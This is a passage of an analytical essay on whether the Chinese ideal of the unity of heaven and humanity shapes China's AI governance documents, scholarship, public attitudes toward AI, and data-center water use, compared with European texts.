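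The national documents are narrower. In the Governance Principles, green development comes under a principle on inclusivity and sharing, alongside reducing regional disparities and closing the digital divide. The only "natural laws" the committee asks anyone to respect are those of AI development. In the Action Plan, "ecosystem" always refers to an industry or a community of programmers, not to nature. These are small points of wording, and some may be partly due to translation, but people who had the unity of humans and nature in mind would probably have written differently.

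The committees called for harmony between humans and machines, but the same article of the Ethical Norms gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction and to shut a system down at any time. This is closer to the harmony of a well-made carriage pole in the *Kaogongji* than to fellowship. The pole was good for the horse and the driver, and its own interests were not considered.

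Framework 2.0 puts more emphasis on control. Sheehan and Singer report that its list of principles for trustworthy AI starts with the danger of losing control, and that it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The previous version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, already began with a "people-centered approach".

The framework's treatment of nature is new but limited. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 adds a category of "derivative" risks, which covers the wider effects of using AI on a large scale, including job losses and pressure on resources and energy. TC260 also wants to sort risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Larger systems generally need more power and water, so considering scale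 accounts for part of their environmental impact. But a data center in a desert would get the same risk level as an identical one beside a large lake, because the criteria don't include local water supply.

The phrase "the unity of heaven and humanity" doesn't appear in either set of 2019 principles, the general provisions of the Ethical Norms, or the Action Plan. The earlier drafters had less reason to use it, because Xi Jinping's list of cultural elements dates from 2023, but the Action Plan came two years after the list. The Beijing Principles, the Governance Principles and the Ethical Norms all use a different image of togetherness, a "community of common destiny". The two national documents explicitly describe it as a community of humanity, which doesn't include nature.

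Officials have since moved from stating principles toward setting procedures. On April 2, 2026, the industry ministry and other departments issued trial measures for reviewing the ethics of AI technology, which the blog post *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduces in machine translation. Their aims, stated in the first article, are to regulate the ethical governance of AI and promote fairness. A review could be a good occasion to consider the effects on a river, because reviewers look at particular projects and can ask where each one gets its water.

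### Is Europe more human-centered?

*The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) gives the best textual evidence for the contrast between European and Chinese policy documents. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines grant human beings "a unique and inalienable moral status of primacy". A position paper that China's foreign ministry published in 2022 calls for people-centered AI and "AI for good", but doesn't mention human primacy. Di Toro believes that the official Chinese documents echo the non-anthropocentrism of Chinese thought.

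The difference in wording could matter, because a European lawyer could cite the primacy clause against an animal's interests, while the Chinese position paper contains no such clause. But the ministry didn't deny human primacy either, and a priority can guide practice without being written down. Di Toro also acknowledges that the European guidelines mention the respect due to all living beings.

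The European texts are at least as explicit about the environment as the Chinese ones. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the eight Chinese principles of 2019 with the seven requirements of the European Union's expert group. One of the European headings is "societal and environmental well-being", while none of the Chinese headings mentions the environment. The EU's AI Act of 2024 names environmental protection in its first article, along with health, safety and fundamental rights. Experts from every continent, one of them Chinese, drafted UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation. It rests on human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm, and Di Toro also counts environmental protection among its foundations. These texts don't show whether Europeans or UNESCO want to protect nature for its own sake, and the Chinese texts don't show this about China either.

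Di Toro also finds traces of Confucianism in the Chinese documents. Under the Ethical Norms, people who work with AI should practice self-reflection and self-discipline. The norms also mention harmony, which Confucius distinguished from conformity. Di Toro links the phrase "AI for good" to Mencius because the Chinese version uses Mencius's word for goodness.

These traces are plausible, but the same words also have more recent sources. As Di Toro mentions, President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" in 2004, so an official who writes "harmony" may be remembering a party slogan. An expert quoted in China Daily considers "AI for good" an international consensus concept and says that China moved closer to global norms by responding to it in Framework 2.0. Both readings could be right, and a phrase that reminds Chinese readers of Mencius and foreigners of a United Nations conference is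 useful to diplomats. But because the phrase has both associations, it is poor evidence that Mencius shaped the policy.

Fung and Etienne call China's approach holistic in a different sense. They mean that the Chinese system treats society as more than the sum of its members, so that the principles benefit citizens by serving the nation. They argue that Europeans remember totalitarianism and prefer rules that protect each individual. The European requirements are accordingly stricter in form. Europeans must make AI fair, while Chinese developers should eliminate prejudice as far as possible. This may be a fair description of the two systems, but it isn't evidence that China is holistic about nature, because a government can put the nation before the individual and still damage the environment.

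### What scholars write about

Chinese scholars might be closer to the ideal than officials are. Di Toro found 151 articles on AI ethics in China's main academic database for the first half of 2025. She does not classify them, but she discusses a few authors who write from within Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, several of whom appear in Bing Song's collection *Intelligence and Wisdom*. Her survey is a good guide to what these traditions can contribute, but it doesn't show how many Chinese scholars draw on them.

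Even these writers often worry mainly about people. Gan Chunsong argues that learning depends on joy, frustration and the bond between teacher and pupil, so students who hand the work to AI lose the part of education that makes people sociable. He wants philosophers to bring affection for relatives and filial piety into the development of AI. JeeLoo Liu proposes a code for robots that includes a rule to help human beings become morally better. These Confucian proposals do not depend on the unity of heaven and humanity.

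Robin R. Wang starts from the Daoist view of nature but uses it to separate humans from machines. She argues that a machine can't flow like the dao, because that flow relies on a spirit that can inhabit the human body, and that AI can't grasp spontaneity. She still thinks AI might learn a "yinyang intelligence" from Daoism that goes beyond binary logic and adapts to the unexpected. Song is more welcoming to machines and wants the basic values of AI ethics to be relevant to all forms of existence, "perhaps even" conscious machines if any ever exist.

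Di Toro observes that Chinese authors on AI ethics cite Western philosophers very often, while European and American authors show little interest in Chinese ones. This makes it hard to isolate a purely Chinese view. For example, an article from Beijing that puts human dignity first may draw on Kant as much as on Confucius.

*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) compares principles from Linking AI Principles, a database of more than 100 frameworks from governments, companies and research institutions around the world. It finds the same ten themes across cultures: fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability, human well-being, sustainability, collaboration, long-term responsibility and human dignity. If this is right, China and the West have much the same official ethics of AI, and both include sustainability but not the moral standing of nature.

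The method is weak, though. Younas identified the themes by interpreting the database's list of keywords. The paper doesn't report how many frameworks contain each theme, so a theme might appear in 95 or in 30, and it doesn't compare Chinese frameworks with the rest. Fung and Etienne cite two earlier reviews that at least reported how much they covered. One grouped the principles in 84 documents into 11 clusters, and the other found 8 themes in 36 documents.

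Frameworks can also use the same word for different commitments. Fung and Etienne point out that both the European and the Chinese lists include privacy, but Europeans want protection from companies and the state, while the Chinese principle leaves the state with full access to personal data. The meaning of "sustainability" could differ in a similar way. To check, two researchers could read each framework without knowing where it came from and record whether it says to protect the environment for people's sake, for its own sake, or without giving a reason. I expect the last group to be by far the largest, in China and elsewhere.

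### Control or connection?

Official texts may not reflect what ordinary people believe. Ge, Xu and colleagues ran two online surveys for *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024). They expected people who see themselves as separate from their surroundings to want control over AI, and those who see themselves as connected to their surroundings to want a connection with it.

A pilot study tested the assumption behind this. The researchers showed 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese participants pictures with two arrows, one for a person's influence on the environment and one for the environment's influence on the person. Participants chose the picture closest to their ideal, on a scale from 1, where the environment dominates, to 7, where the person does. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62, which is slightly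 on the environment's side of the midpoint of 4.

In the main study, each participant read about one of six future systems, such as an AI that manages a home, teaches, or monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected with it. They also made nine choices between a more passive AI and one with more power to influence people, such as one with feelings or autonomy. The table's last column gives the effect size η², the share of the variation in answers that is associated with group membership.

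| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 0.05 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 0.17 |
| Preferred power to influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 0.33 |

The biggest differences concern what AI should be like. Each choice was scored 1 or 2, so the averages can be converted into percentages. About 82 percent of the Chinese participants preferred an AI with feelings, compared with 24 percent of the European Americans. For an AI that both gives care to people and needs it from them, the figures were 59 and 17 percent. Among the Chinese participants, 52 percent wanted AI to interact with people on terms set by the AI, which conflicts with the Ethical Norms.

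The difference over control is much smaller. The Chinese average of 3.72 is still well above the midpoint of 3 and almost the same as the Chinese average for connection, so Chinese respondents wanted connection without giving up control.

Ge and colleagues also checked whether wanting control over AI or connection with it could explain the Chinese preference for a more influential AI. By their estimates, these wishes together account for a little under half of the gap between Chinese and European Americans. But participants answered everything in one sitting, so the preference could also influence the wishes. For example, a person who imagines an AI with feelings has more reason to want a connection with it.

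The researchers acknowledge that the samples were small, the measures were new, and survey answers may not predict how people treat a real machine. The Chinese participants were younger than the others, reported higher positions on their country's income ladder and included more men, 70 percent compared with 46 percent of the European Americans. About a third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. The differences in the groups' answers remained when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and also when they put the inattentive participants back in. However, the Americans took the surveys in English and the Chinese took them in Chinese, and no adjustment can guarantee that "connection" or "autonomy" means quite the same in both languages.

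A more basic problem for the unity of heaven and humanity is that the pilot study defined "environment" as everything outside a person, including objects, other people, social norms and cultural ideas, rather than as nature specifically. Someone who wants the environment to have more influence may be thinking of family or social norms.

The main study included an AI for wildlife conservation, but the researchers combined the answers for all six systems. Only about 19 Chinese participants would have read about that one, too few to show whether they thought differently about animals. The study therefore also doesn't test Xu and Ge's argument, in their essay on AI as a child of Mother Earth, that people who treat AI less as a servant will treat nature better.

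The surveys also did not include questions about whether participants had read Mencius or believed that heaven and humans are one. Ge and colleagues mention philosophical traditions as a source of the connected view of the self, but their results suggest that it can have other sources. African Americans wanted significantly more connection with AI than European Americans did, and Zhang Zai's philosophy is unlikely to explain that difference. Family life, schooling, films and experience with technology could all produce similar differences.

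Older polls raise the same difficulty. Fung and Etienne cite a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 66 percent of people in Taiwan and 65 percent in Japan thought AI was good for society, compared with 37 percent in France. India was slightly ahead of both at 67 percent, so the high figures may not reflect a shared Confucian heritage. Fung and Etienne explain Chinese optimism partly by trust in the government, favorable media coverage and a science fiction tradition with fewer murderous robots. Trust can't fully explain the optimism either, since they note that the Japanese have relatively little trust in their government.

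Researchers could test the ideal's influence more directly by describing it in modern words, without naming its source, and asking participants how far they agree. If agreement predicted a wish for connection among the Chinese participants, and controlling for agreement narrowed the gap between countries, the ideal would plausibly be part of the explanation. Researchers would still find it hard to tell whether people learned it from the classics or from their families.

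### From words to water

An ideal can also influence practice without appearing in a rule or a survey. It might, for example, affect how China builds data centers, which need electricity, land and often water. The Action Plan proposes that countries jointly set standards for the energy and water efficiency of AI, and it promotes low-power chips and efficient algorithms. It also recommends using AI to respond to climate change and protect biodiversity.

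Efficiency is a good aim, but it doesn't limit how much water a data center takes from a river. A data center can meet a strict efficiency standard for each computation and still draw more water in total by running more computations, just as a cheaper chatbot attracts more questions. Officials who gave the river moral standing would first determine how much water the data center could take without harming it, then let the owner compute as much as that allows.

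So far, Chinese experts seem to worry about energy at least partly because there may be too little of it for AI. A Tsinghua University review of 2025 lists energy constraints and competition for computing power as the two "bottlenecks" for building AI infrastructure. This concern is about a natural limit on AI rather than the damage AI does to nature.

National totals for electricity or water use would reveal little about the ideal's influence, because a country that builds more data centers will use more of both, whatever its philosophical traditions. A single planning decision could reveal more. If planners moved a data center to protect a marsh, even though the nearest town wanted the jobs and had plenty of water, they would have acted as if the marsh itself mattered. But they might have been following an ordinary conservation law rather than the ideal.

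Principles can turn into binding rules quickly in China. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after the first framework. Standards for labeling AI-generated content have since taken effect, and ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. So the sentence about resources and energy, which isn't binding yet, could become binding too. But Sheehan and Singer also find that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and that the government currently gives more weight to development than to risk.

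### Is the ideal decoration?

Some evidence supports the skeptical view that the talk of harmony is decoration, or soft power, an attempt to win influence abroad through attractive values. According to KBC's *Toward a Shared Future*, a foreign ministry spokesman presented the Action Plan as a reflection of "China's wisdom". A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls it mystifying that China should publish an ethics code for AI while using facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Sheehan and Singer say China's talk about AI safety has been mostly symbolic, though they think the detail in Framework 2.0 may be giving it real weight.

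These criticisms concern ethics codes and safety, and they fit the unity of heaven and humanity less well. The Action Plan, which officials addressed to the whole world, was the obvious place to decorate their AI policy with an ancient and attractive phrase, but they didn't use this one there. If the phrase is decoration anywhere in official writing, it is in speeches and articles about culture and ecology, such as the one in *Qiushi*. In AI ethics, it is mainly scholars who use it.

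Defenders of the ideal can also reply that ideals are supposed to differ from practice, because otherwise nobody could use them to criticize it. Some countries that torture prisoners have signed treaties against torture, and the prisoners' lawyers can cite those treaties. Similarly, a farmer whose well dries up after a data center opens nearby could quote the Party's own journal on living in harmony with nature, which officials would find harder to dismiss than a quotation from the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess.

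The reply correctly explains why even an insincere endorsement can be worth having, but it depends on the farmer being able to speak up and be heard. A government that polices political speech and decides what its classics mean can also decide that they have nothing to do with his complaint. The ideal would be an effective basis for criticism if a newspaper printed his letter, a court let him see the data center's water records, and the owner had to answer him.
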